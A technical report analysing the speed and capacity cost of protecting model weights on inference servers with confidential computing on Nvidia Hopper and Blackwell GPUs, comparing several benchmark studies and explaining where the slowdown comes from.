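# What it costs in speed and capacity to harden large AI inference fleets

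## What is being protected and how slowdown is measured

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Inference is running the finished model on requests, and an inference fleet is the set of servers, each usually holding several GPUs, that a company uses for this. Hardening the fleet means making the weights difficult to steal from the servers while the model runs. Encryption and isolation add work on every server, so the same GPUs produce fewer tokens per second (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), or each user waits longer for an answer. A developer can make up for lost output by paying for more GPUs, but whether it will is least certain for the copies of its strongest model that it runs for its own research, because no customer demands security for those copies and competitors may be using the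 same number of GPUs to move faster.

### How a running model exposes its weights

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed more than thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and concluded that a thief who has a model's weights has most of the product. To use the model without restrictions or monitoring, the thief would then need only inference hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

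Model weights can stay encrypted on disk when not in use. But inference requires full access to the decrypted weights because GPUs multiply the actual numbers, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would remove this requirement, but it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

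On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights pass from main memory to the GPU's memory over the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the parties who could read them along the way or once they arrive: the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines), the host's operating system, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access. An administrator who controls the hypervisor has the same access as the hypervisor, and so does an intruder who has stolen the administrator's credentials.

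Each additional copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal its weights. Suppose a model fills one eight-GPU server and its developer runs 2,000 copies. The decrypted weights then sit in 2,000 machines, each with its own hypervisor and cabling, and a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. RAND warns that less secure copies leave the weights open to theft however thorough the security is elsewhere, and it counts internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, among the environments that need protection. If a developer hardened its customer-facing servers but left its research copies on ordinary machines, thieves could target the research copies instead. Research copies are also difficult to harden, because popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights.

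### Four kinds of hardening

Confidential computing protects against the privileged host. The serving program runs in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a matching confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and exchanges encrypted data with the confidential VM through a shared staging area called the bounce buffer.

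None of this helps if the host can start a doctored program in the confidential VM and have it hand over the weights. Attestation prevents this. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected program sends a key server a hardware-signed report containing a fingerprint of the software the machine loaded and a fresh public key. The key server compares the fingerprint with the expected value. Only if the two match, it encrypts the key to the weights with that public key and sends it back. Altering the software changes the fingerprint, so an administrator who does this does not receive the key. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It therefore adds to the time needed to start a copy of the model. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this added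 time.

Encrypted links protect data in transit between chips and between machines. Confidential mode already covers PCIe. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs also exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between them. Blackwell introduced encryption for NVLink. Traffic between servers needs separate protection.

Hardened serving software is necessary because the program inside the protected area handles the decrypted weights and could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads and runs models, with as few outside libraries as possible, source code open to audit, and a build process that another party can repeat to confirm that the program matches its source. Restricting operator access removes the tools staff normally use to inspect a running system, such as monitoring agents and remote logins, and can also remove administrative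 controls for duplicating or reconfiguring a machine. The effect of these two measures on speed and capacity is harder to determine than that of encryption because an experimenter can't turn either one on or off with a single switch.

How much of this a developer needs depends on the thief it has in mind. RAND distinguishes five security levels. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, among them many state-sponsored groups. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. At SL4 RAND asks for confidential computing where it is available, on these conditions:

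- The protected environment resists physical attack. GPU implementations did not meet this condition in 2024, by RAND's account.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the protected environment and never leaves it.
- Only signed code, specified and audited in advance, runs there, and it outputs nothing but the model's response.

The condition on keys covers more than the exchange with an outside key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it as effectively requiring the key-management service to run inside the protected environment too, which they describe as difficult to engineer.

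SL5 includes everything in SL4 and adds a choice between two ways of holding the weights. One is a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month. The other is a device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit for cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights in a tamperproof enclosure and permit only inference and fine-tuning. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that serving models under it would take more research and development. The published measurements of confidential computing measure the slowdown from one component of SL4, not from SL4 as a whole or from SL5.

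### Prefill, decode and the two delays

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a large burst of arithmetic, and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. The GPU stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

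Each phase has its own measure of delay. Time to first token runs from the arrival of the request to the first output token and depends mostly on prefill. Time per output token, or inter-token latency, is the average interval between tokens after the first one arrives. In a hypothetical request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 201-token answer, if the first token arrives after 300 milliseconds and each later token takes another 10 milliseconds, the answer is complete after 0.3 + 200 × 0.01 = 2.3 seconds.

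The GPU produces 100 tokens per second while decoding for this one user. This is inefficient because the GPU spends much of each step fetching weights from its memory, and a single fetch can serve many requests. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch and advances all of them by one token per step. The number of requests in progress at once is the concurrency. If a step for 32 requests takes 16 milliseconds, each user waits somewhat longer per token, but the GPU produces 32 / 0.016 = 2,000 tokens per second in total.

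If protection adds a fixed 2 milliseconds to every step, the lone user's step grows from 10 to 12 milliseconds, and the GPU loses 16.7% of its output. With 32 requests, the step grows from 16 to 18 milliseconds, and the loss is 11.1%. A slowdown figure for confidential computing therefore means little without the concurrency used in the measurement. Prompt and answer lengths matter too, because they set the balance between prefill and decode. Some overhead, such as link encryption, grows with the volume of data, so the percentage loss it causes does not necessarily shrink as the batch gets larger.

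### From a slowdown to a number of GPUs

Published results come as slowdown factors, as percentages of added time and as percentages of lost output, and it is easy to confuse them. Let s be the slowdown factor, the throughput without protection divided by the throughput with it. The throughput loss L is then

L = 1 − 1/s

and the number of GPUs needed for the same total output rises by the factor

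1 / (1 − L) = s.

A fleet of 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss of throughput, and about 640 more to make up for a 39% loss. This assumes the developer adds complete copies of the model and keeps each as busy as before. Every added server also holds another copy of the weights that has to be protected.

This distinction affects how many GPUs are needed to make up for the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it on unmodified vLLM, a widely used serving program. Elsewhere in their paper they refer to the effect as "about 50%", which matches the increase in time per step. Throughput fell by 33%, and restoring it would take one and a half times the GPUs, whereas a 50% loss of throughput would take twice as many.

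A longer time per output token also does not translate exactly into lost throughput. In the worst case that Asad and Grunseid measured on a single GPU with another serving program, SGLang, before any correction for confidential mode, output at a concurrency of 64 fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 38.9%. Time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, a factor of 1.51, which alone would imply a loss of only 34%. Throughput over a whole test also includes the wait for first tokens, which grew by 58%. Where a study reports throughput directly, that figure is the better basis for estimating how many GPUs are needed.

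Adding GPUs restores the fleet's total output, but does not alone restore the speed of individual requests. A research agent that must write 50,000 tokens in sequence needs 274 seconds at 5.48 milliseconds per token and 414 seconds at 8.28 milliseconds, regardless of how many other copies are running.

### The four Blackwell studies

Hopper was the first generation of Nvidia GPUs to offer confidential computing, and Blackwell followed it. Most of the public evidence on Blackwell comes from four studies, each of which compares a protected and an unprotected run of the same workload. One is by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, and another is by Nvidia. The other two are *The Serialized Bridge*, by Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, by Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil. The serving programs in the table,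 which include Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, receive requests, form the batches and direct the GPU.

| Study | GPUs | Serving software | Repeats | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid (Confidential.ai) | B200 | SGLang, with and without patches; vLLM | Mostly single runs; key configurations five times per arm | Host, disks, GPUs and workload |
| Yin and Wang (Phala) | B300 and RTX Pro 6000, with an H200 (Hopper) as a check | vLLM | Single runs | Test harness and virtual-machine image |
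| Verma and Drean (Tinfoil) | B300 and H200 (Hopper) | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Generally one run per point | Serving software, model, workload and GPU configuration |
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang with patches | Not stated | "All other variables" |

Asad and Grunseid, like Verma and Drean, switched the GPU's confidential mode and the CPU's memory encryption on and off together, so their totals do not separate the two. In the tests by Asad and Grunseid and by NVIDIA, the unprotected run also took place in a virtual machine, so the comparisons leave out the slowdown from virtualization itself. A developer that now runs its models directly on the server would have to add that slowdown.

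The studies also disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Verma and Drean, as well as Yin and Wang, write that confidential mode blocks outside access to the memory but does not encrypt it. The second account is better supported, because Yin and Wang take it from a published reconstruction of the GPU's architecture, while Asad and Grunseid state that they audited no security property.

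Single runs are unreliable for measuring slowdowns of a few percent. Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in one run at about two percentage points in either direction, and their tables support this estimate. For the same configuration, two single runs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, while two sessions of five runs per arm gave 3.6% and 2.8%. In an early test, a GPU still in a bad state from previous work showed a loss of 16% when the correct figure was 2%. A difference of a point or two between studies is therefore uninformative. The difference between 3% and 39% is far too large to be noise of this kind, and Yin and Wang likewise offer their single runs as support for large effects only.

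The choice of what to time can affect the measured slowdown more than noise does. Yin and Wang report a loss of 13% for a 27-billion-parameter model over a whole benchmark, and 26% for the same model in a somewhat different configuration when they counted only the steady state after warm-up. When they sent requests to another model at a fixed, slow rate of 1.19 per second, the loss was 1.1%, because the path between CPU and GPU was idle most of the time. That last figure applies to a lightly loaded service, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how many GPUs a fleet needs if it is kept busy around the clock.

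All four studies come from companies with an apparent stake in the answer. NVIDIA makes the hardware, and Tinfoil runs every model it serves inside a hardware enclave. Phala and Confidential.ai appear to be in the same line of business. NVIDIA's presentation reflects its stake, advertising 98% of unprotected performance above a table where throughput losses range from 1.0% to 7.5%. Not all the results are flattering, however. Verma and Drean report that the interval between tokens more than doubled in their worst case.

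## Why traffic between the CPU and the GPU becomes slow

In confidential mode, a GPU does arithmetic at nearly its normal speed. The slowdown comes from its exchanges with the CPU. At every decode step, the CPU sends the GPU commands and small amounts of data, and reads back the tokens the GPU produces. Each exchange must pass through the bounce buffer and requires extra work from the CPU.

### The path of one copy

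Without confidential computing, a program moves data to the GPU by leaving it in main memory and queuing a copy command. A copy engine, a unit on the GPU that only moves data, then reads the data directly from main memory over PCIe and writes it to the GPU's memory. This is called direct memory access (DMA). The CPU takes no part in the transfer, so it can prepare other work in the meantime.

The GPU cannot use DMA to reach a confidential VM's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the route that data takes instead:

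1. The data starts in the confidential VM's private memory.
2. Nvidia's driver software, running on the CPU inside the confidential VM, encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting changes. The driver and the GPU agreed on the keys at start-up.
3. The driver places the encrypted data in the bounce buffer, in memory that the host can also read.
4. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
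5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it into the protected region of the GPU's memory.

Data returning to the CPU takes the same route in reverse, with the GPU encrypting it and the CPU decrypting it. Both sides also keep a running count of messages and mix it into the encryption, so an attacker on the host can't record a message and send it again later. The count also means messages on each channel have to arrive in a fixed order.

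Asad and Grunseid traced the CPU's share of this work. While about 8 GiB of data moved from a B200 to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Each call decrypted about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffers that Nvidia's driver manages for the GPU. They found that only disk and network traffic passed through Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer, which Verma and Drean give as an example of the staging area.

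### The path of one kernel launch

A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and a kernel launch is the CPU's command to run it. On an ordinary server, the CPU writes the command into a queue in main memory and signals the GPU, which fetches the command by direct memory access (DMA). The launch also needs the function's arguments and a small block of settings, such as how to divide the work among the GPU's processors.

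How a kernel launch travels in confidential mode is less certain than how a copy does, because the part of Nvidia's driver that issues launches is closed source. Gu and colleagues suggest, in what they call "reasoned speculation", that the driver probably encrypts the launch's arguments and settings and leaves them in the bounce buffer. A security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, would then fetch, check and decrypt them before the kernel can start.

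Researchers traced a comparable path in the open-source driver that moves memory pages between the CPU and GPU. A standing command on the GPU decrypts the next command into protected memory. The decrypted command then runs and starts the actual work, so one instruction from the CPU requires several operations on the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the launch delay to a different controller, the GPU System Processor, and its encrypted command channel. But Gu and colleagues found that this controller communicates only with the driver component in the operating system's kernel, which has little to do with ordinary launches, so SEC2 is the more likely cause. The measured delay is the same whichever controller is responsible. Verma and Drean add that most of the delay comes from set-up before the encryption rather than the encryption itself, and they expect Nvidia to be able to reduce it.

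### Why arithmetic on the GPU is almost free

Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large matrices 99.8% as fast with protection as without it, at 1,569.8 trillion operations per second compared with 1,573.7 trillion. They also recorded 96,000 multiplications as a single command, so the CPU had nothing to do between them. The chain took 7.038 seconds with protection and 7.029 seconds without it.

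The GPU loses so little because its processors work on unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU uses them. Access control protects them there. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once the GPU's compute units start using that region, they cannot reach anything outside it.

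The researchers tested part of this firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading every address in the 16 MB window through which a host normally accesses the GPU's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 0.02% did, and nearly all the others returned zero.

Other descriptions of the memory are less precise. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study of CPU and GPU enclaves, states that Hopper leaves its memory unprotected and that Blackwell introduces memory encryption, but the researchers had no Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but their description of the data path applies encryption only to what enters or leaves the GPU. These statements are not evidence that Blackwell encrypts data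 between the GPU and its memory, though there is no direct evidence against it either, because Gu and colleagues examined only Hopper.

Fast memory access doesn't show whether the GPU's memory is encrypted, since a cipher built into the hardware could also be fast. Yin and Wang also found an exception to the GPU running at full speed. With confidential mode on, the rate at which a B300 reads and writes its own memory fell from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, a ratio of 0.912. They call the drop modest and still list memory among the things that confidential mode doesn't affect.

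A real loss of 9% would matter, because decode spends much of its time fetching weights from that memory. A decode step limited entirely by memory would take almost 10% longer, and no change to the serving software could recover that time. Two results suggest that the loss does not affect inference. The chain of 96,000 multiplications used 6.4 GB of weights, far more than the GPU's caches hold, and slowed by only 0.1%. Asad and Grunseid also measured losses below 1% on a single B200 with patched serving software. The 0.912 measurement comes from a single run, and nobody has explained it.

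The driver also reserves 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB of memory, according to Asad and Grunseid.

### Large copies lose most of their speed

Yin and Wang measured sustained copying from CPU to GPU on a B300 at 55.5 GB/s without protection and 11.3 GB/s with it. In the other direction, the rate fell from 57.4 to 12.1 GB/s. With protection, copying to the GPU ran at 10.0 GB/s on an H200, which is a Hopper GPU, and at 11.5 to 11.7 GB/s on an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell card. Three quite different GPUs reached nearly the same speed, so the limit must lie in the protected path and not in the GPU.

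Programmers normally speed up copying by running several copies at once. In CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, they can put the copies into separate streams, which are command queues that the GPU may work through in parallel. This did not help in confidential mode. On the RTX Pro 6000, a test program copied at 4.9 to 5.0 GB/s however many streams it used. Tiny copies did not overlap either. In confidential mode, a 32-byte copy from GPU to CPU took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen. With confidential mode off, the extra streams cut the time from 17 to 13 microseconds.

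Opening more contexts did help. A context is a program's session with the GPU, with its own memory and streams. With 24 contexts in one program, the total rate on the RTX Pro 6000 rose from about 5 to about 35 GB/s. On the B300, several processes running at once reached 34.2 GB/s to the GPU and 40.0 GB/s from it, or between 60 and 70% of the unprotected speed. Yin and Wang conclude that all copies within a context share a small, fixed pool of secure channels, though they could not observe the channels directly. They quote Nvidia's operations guide, which mentions a system-wide restriction on the number of such channels. Contexts are slow to create, so a program gains from them only if it opens them in advance.

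### Whether the cipher is to blame

Yin and Wang tested whether the CPU's encryption was the bottleneck by disabling parts of its encryption hardware. Disabling the AES instructions cut combined traffic in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, so the CPU's encryption is on the data path. But disabling only the newer instructions, which encrypt several blocks at a time, cut traffic by only 3.4%. If the cipher's speed had been the limit, traffic should have fallen far more.

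This result applies best to many contexts working at once, because a single context on the B300 does not reach 40.4 GB/s even with both directions combined. For one large copy, the cipher matters more. Asad and Grunseid found that it occupied about 77% of one CPU core while they copied blocks of 64 MB. That core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and the copies ran at about 10 GB/s. More CPU threads didn't help, because the secure session for each GPU runs on a single core. The rate to the GPU was 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

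The cipher's speed hardly affects decode, because decode moves so little data between the CPU and the GPU. The speeds below are Asad and Grunseid's measurements on a B200 in confidential mode, and the times are data size divided by speed.

| Size of one copy | Measured speed | Time for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 31 microseconds |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | about 35 microseconds |
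| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | about 145 microseconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | about 7,000 microseconds |

Copying 64 KB instead of 4 KB adds only about 4 microseconds, because almost all the time of a small copy is fixed overhead. A decode step moves only a few kilobytes, so the number of crossings between the CPU and the GPU is what matters during decode. Bandwidth matters for bulk transfers, especially loading the weights.

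### Copies that make the CPU wait

A program can request an asynchronous copy, which lets the CPU carry on while the data moves. The copy normally uses pinned memory, which is main memory that the operating system has locked in place so that the GPU can read it by DMA. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, the same request blocks the CPU thread until the transfer finishes. The call takes longer to return but produces no error message.

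Verma and Drean explain why this slows decoding even when the copy is tiny. At the end of each decode step, the GPU has a new token for every request, which the CPU has to read. Normally the CPU queues that copy and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. Suppose the GPU needs 5 milliseconds for a step and the CPU needs 2 milliseconds to prepare the next one. If the two overlap, a step takes 5 milliseconds. If the copy call blocks the CPU thread until the GPU has finished, preparation starts only afterwards and the step takes 7 milliseconds. The extra 2 milliseconds come from the lost overlap rather than from moving a few hundred bytes, so a faster cipher would not remove them, but rearranging the serving software can.

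Pinned memory also loses its speed advantage. Verma and Drean copied from both kinds of main memory to a B300:

| Source of the copy | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4 to 11 GB/s |
| Ordinary (pageable) memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

In a confidential VM, pinned memory, which programmers choose for speed, has become slower than unpinned memory. Pinning normally helps because it allows DMA straight from the program's memory, which a confidential VM rules out. This explains why the advantage disappears, but not why pinned memory is slower. Verma and Drean's best guess is that Nvidia has not yet optimised the pinned path for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that their system does not support pinned buffers at all, and their patched serving software no longer requests them.

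### What launches add to a decode step

Asad and Grunseid timed launches on one B200 with a small test program that contained no serving software. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, which is about 12 microseconds more, or 4.6 times as long. (They describe this as a factor of 3.5, which is the increase divided by the original time.) Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost the same time in both cases, 1.62 microseconds without confidential mode and 1.67 with it.

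With eight GPUs in the same confidential VM, a launch took about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid infer that launch time grows with the number of GPUs. Verma and Drean's measurements on the B300 suggest a single jump instead, because the overhead doubled from one GPU to two, when Blackwell switches to its multi-GPU mode. They could not explain the jump, which did not occur on Hopper.

If none of the added launch time overlaps with other work, its effect on a decode step is simple to calculate:

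added time per decode step = launches per step × added time per launch

Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic decode step that imitates a model with 36 layers and five matrix multiplications per layer, and needs about 181 launches. When the CPU issued every launch separately, a step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.41 times as long. The increase was 3,714 microseconds, about 20.5 microseconds per launch. At 12.25 microseconds per launch, the formula predicts an increase of about 2,200 microseconds, which is the right order of magnitude but 40% too low for this test.

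A CUDA graph removes most of the launches. The program records a fixed sequence of launches once, and the CPU then replays the sequence with one command. Putting the whole synthetic step in a single graph reduced the number of commands the CPU sent but left the GPU's arithmetic unchanged. The step then took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, a factor of 1.04.

Asad and Grunseid regard 1.04 as an unrealistic floor, since serving programs don't capture a whole step in one graph. vLLM splits its recording at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones), and each piece needs commands of its own. They tested vLLM with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time on one B200, the run behind the 1,772 and 1,179 tokens per second in the previous section. Every step produces eight tokens, so the length of a step follows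 directly:

- without protection, 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds
- with protection, 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 milliseconds
- added time, 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 milliseconds
- implied number of launches, 2,280 / 12.25 ≈ 186

Asad and Grunseid arrived at about 185 launches by dividing the added time by the time per launch. They report no separate count of vLLM's launches, so their claim that their test program predicted the serving penalty "to the submission" is too strong. The figure is plausible for a graph split into many pieces, but some of the 2.28 milliseconds could just as well come from copies that block the CPU.

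As a second check, in the same run without any graphs, output fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so a step grew from 32.5 to 63.0 milliseconds. By the formula, that increase would require roughly 2,500 launches per step. This is also possible, since Verma and Drean put the usual number at hundreds to thousands, but again there is no launch count to confirm it.

Asad and Grunseid project that with larger batches, the 2.28 milliseconds would equal about 15% of the unprotected step instead of half, which implies an unprotected step of about 15 milliseconds. They did not measure this case.

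### Why the published fixed costs differ so much

The fixed delay for one exchange between CPU and GPU ranges from 3 to 330 microseconds across the studies, and one operation took over 1,000. Most of the spread arises because the researchers timed different things. All times in the table are in microseconds.

| What the time covers | Without protection | With protection | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
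| Setting up the cipher for a small copy | none | 3 to 6 | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| One kernel launch | 3.45 | 15.7 | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| One kernel launch, as part of a long series | 7.4 | 26 | Verma and Drean, B300 |
| One kernel launch plus waiting for its result | 14 | 55 | Verma and Drean, B300 |
| A whole 4 KB copy | not given | about 31 (calculated) | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| A whole 32-byte copy from GPU to CPU | 17 | 40 | Yin and Wang, RTX Pro 6000 |
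| "Setup cost" of one copy to the GPU | not given | about 330 (inferred) | Yin and Wang |
| Allocating new memory and copying it to the GPU | 31.7 | 1,389 | Yin and Wang, B300 |

Setting up the cipher takes a few microseconds. The whole copy, including that setup, staging and transfer, takes 30 to 40 microseconds. Two teams found this range on different GPUs.

Yin and Wang describe a fixed delay of 330 microseconds on every crossing between the CPU and the GPU, which is inconsistent with their own test, where a complete small copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds. The 330 figure is for copies to the GPU, but the difference in direction is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap, because copies in both directions run at similar speeds in all the bandwidth tests. Yin and Wang also acknowledge that they inferred the 330 microseconds from timing inside the virtual machine and did not trace the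 driver or the copy engine, and they don't show how they derived the figure.

Their profile of vLLM, running a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests, attributes 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of slowdown to 1,138 calls that allocate new memory and copy it to the GPU. Each call took 1,389 microseconds instead of 31.7. Copies into memory that the program had already allocated took 31 microseconds instead of 25, although some of these may never have left the GPU. vLLM made about six of the slow calls per decode step. At an added 1,357 microseconds each, they would lengthen the step by 8.1 milliseconds, close to the measured increase of 8.7 milliseconds. An added 330 microseconds per call would account for only 2 milliseconds of that increase.

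Changing the order in which vLLM schedules its work removed most of the slowdown. Yin and Wang tried reusing the same memory to avoid allocation, but the step got no faster. The most likely explanation is that the slow calls spent most of their time waiting for other work, since copies within a context cannot overlap. If so, the 1,389 and 330 microseconds both include waiting and depend on the program. The better estimate for a single crossing with nothing ahead of it is 30 to 40 microseconds.

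Yin and Wang's profile also conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's explanation of what slows vLLM down. Asad and Grunseid blame launches, but Yin and Wang rule them out because running without CUDA graphs slowed the protected and unprotected systems equally. Verma and Drean, however, found that running vLLM without graphs raised the overhead of confidential mode by another 25 to 35 percentage points, and Asad and Grunseid's own figures without graphs are consistent with this.

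Launches probably do add time, but how much they add compared with blocking copies may depend on the model, the version of vLLM and the number of requests. To predict the slowdown of its own serving software, a developer has to account for both. These delays will persist as long as data has to pass through the bounce buffer. The TDISP standard is meant to remove that step by letting the GPU access a confidential VM's memory directly, but Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's driver release 590 still supported only the bounce buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell.

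## Measured losses on a single GPU and how much software recovers

Slow launches and blocking copies add time to every decode step. Whether a service loses 1% or 40% of its output depends on how long its steps would take without the added time and how its software arranges the CPU's work around them. Tests on a single GPU show this most clearly because they involve no traffic between GPUs.

### Where the figure of 7% comes from

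The belief that confidential inference has less than 7% overhead goes back to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), in which Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran three models in vLLM on an H100 and an H200. They measured output both for one request at a time and for batches as large as vLLM could form. They concluded that overhead is below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long sequences.

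| Model | GPU | Loss, one request at a time | Loss, full batches | Added time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | H100 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | H200 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 21% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | H100 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | H200 | 6.2% | 7.4% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | H100 | none | none | none |
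| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | H200 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 4% |

On the H200, the loss exceeds 7% in at least one column for each of the two smaller models, and a heading in the same study gives the average as "less than 9%".

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence than it looks. To fit the model on one GPU, Zhu and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits each, or about 35 GB. An H100 of the type they used can read that much memory in about 9 milliseconds, but each token took 403 milliseconds, so something in the software was extremely slow. Confidential mode added about 0.55 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model on the same GPU. The same delay would add only 0.1% to a token that takes 403 milliseconds. A well-tuned large model generates tokens much faster, so it would lose a larger share of its speed. Verma and Drean report a similar pattern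 on one H200, where throughput fell 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one, but they don't give the settings.

### A newer test on the H100

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found losses about twice as large. They compared standard and confidential instances of a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and 26 virtual CPUs, using Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

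One set of tests sent requests at a fixed rate. The other, called a closed loop, kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever one finished. Each closed-loop test ran three times.

| Model and load | Without protection | With protection | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 10 requests sent per second | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests sent per second | 994 tokens/s | 820 tokens/s | 17.5% |
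| Mistral-7B, 100 requests in progress | 1.54 requests/s | 1.32 requests/s | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 32 requests in progress | 0.97 requests/s | 0.84 requests/s | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 40 or 50 requests in progress | 1.01 requests/s | 0.84 requests/s | 16.8% |

Wang and colleagues give larger percentages, such as 17.7% instead of 15.0%, because they divide the difference between the unprotected and protected figures by the protected one. Their percentages therefore match the percentage of extra GPUs needed to restore the output. They advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, which fits their measurements.

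Their delays at a fixed rate need a different reading. Average time to first token rose from 280 to 341 seconds for Mistral and from 395 to 504 seconds for Qwen. Waits of several minutes arise because the tests sent requests five to seven times faster than the server could finish them, so a queue built up throughout. If requests arrive at a rate r and the server finishes them at a rate m, the k-th request waits for about

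k × (1/m − 1/r)

The reported figures imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so for Mistral m was about 1.46 requests per second without protection and 1.24 with it. The formula then predicts a 21% longer wait for Mistral and 26% for Qwen, close to the measured increases of 21.8% and 27.8%. The lower throughput therefore explains most of these delays, and they are little help in estimating how much longer a prompt takes on a server that can keep up with incoming requests.

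In closed-loop tests, Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 concurrent requests with protection and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without, because only the protected server was already full. A developer that sized its fleet from tests at light load would miss this difference. Mistral's throughput levelled off between 80 and 100 requests in both modes. At 32 and 48 requests, Mistral produced the first token about 20% sooner with protection. Wang and colleagues could not identify the cause because they did no low-level profiling.

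Other recent results on Hopper are close to these. With vLLM's default settings, Yin and Wang measured 3,497 tokens per second on an unprotected H200 and 3,106 on a protected one, a loss of 11%. When they stopped vLLM from preparing the next step in advance, the unprotected figure fell to 3,174 and the protected one rose to 3,133, a difference of 1.3%. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 tests used a version of vLLM that did not yet prepare steps in advance by default. That probably explains part of the gap between the old and new results, since the older version overlapped little work and protection could therefore reduce the overlap only a little.

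### One kind of GPU, losses from under 1% to 39%

Asad and Grunseid found the widest range on Blackwell, with three models that each ran on a single B200 in SGLang.

| Model | Overlap scheduling | Patches for confidential mode | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | off | no | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | no | 34.4 to 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | on | yes | −0.2 to 0.6% |

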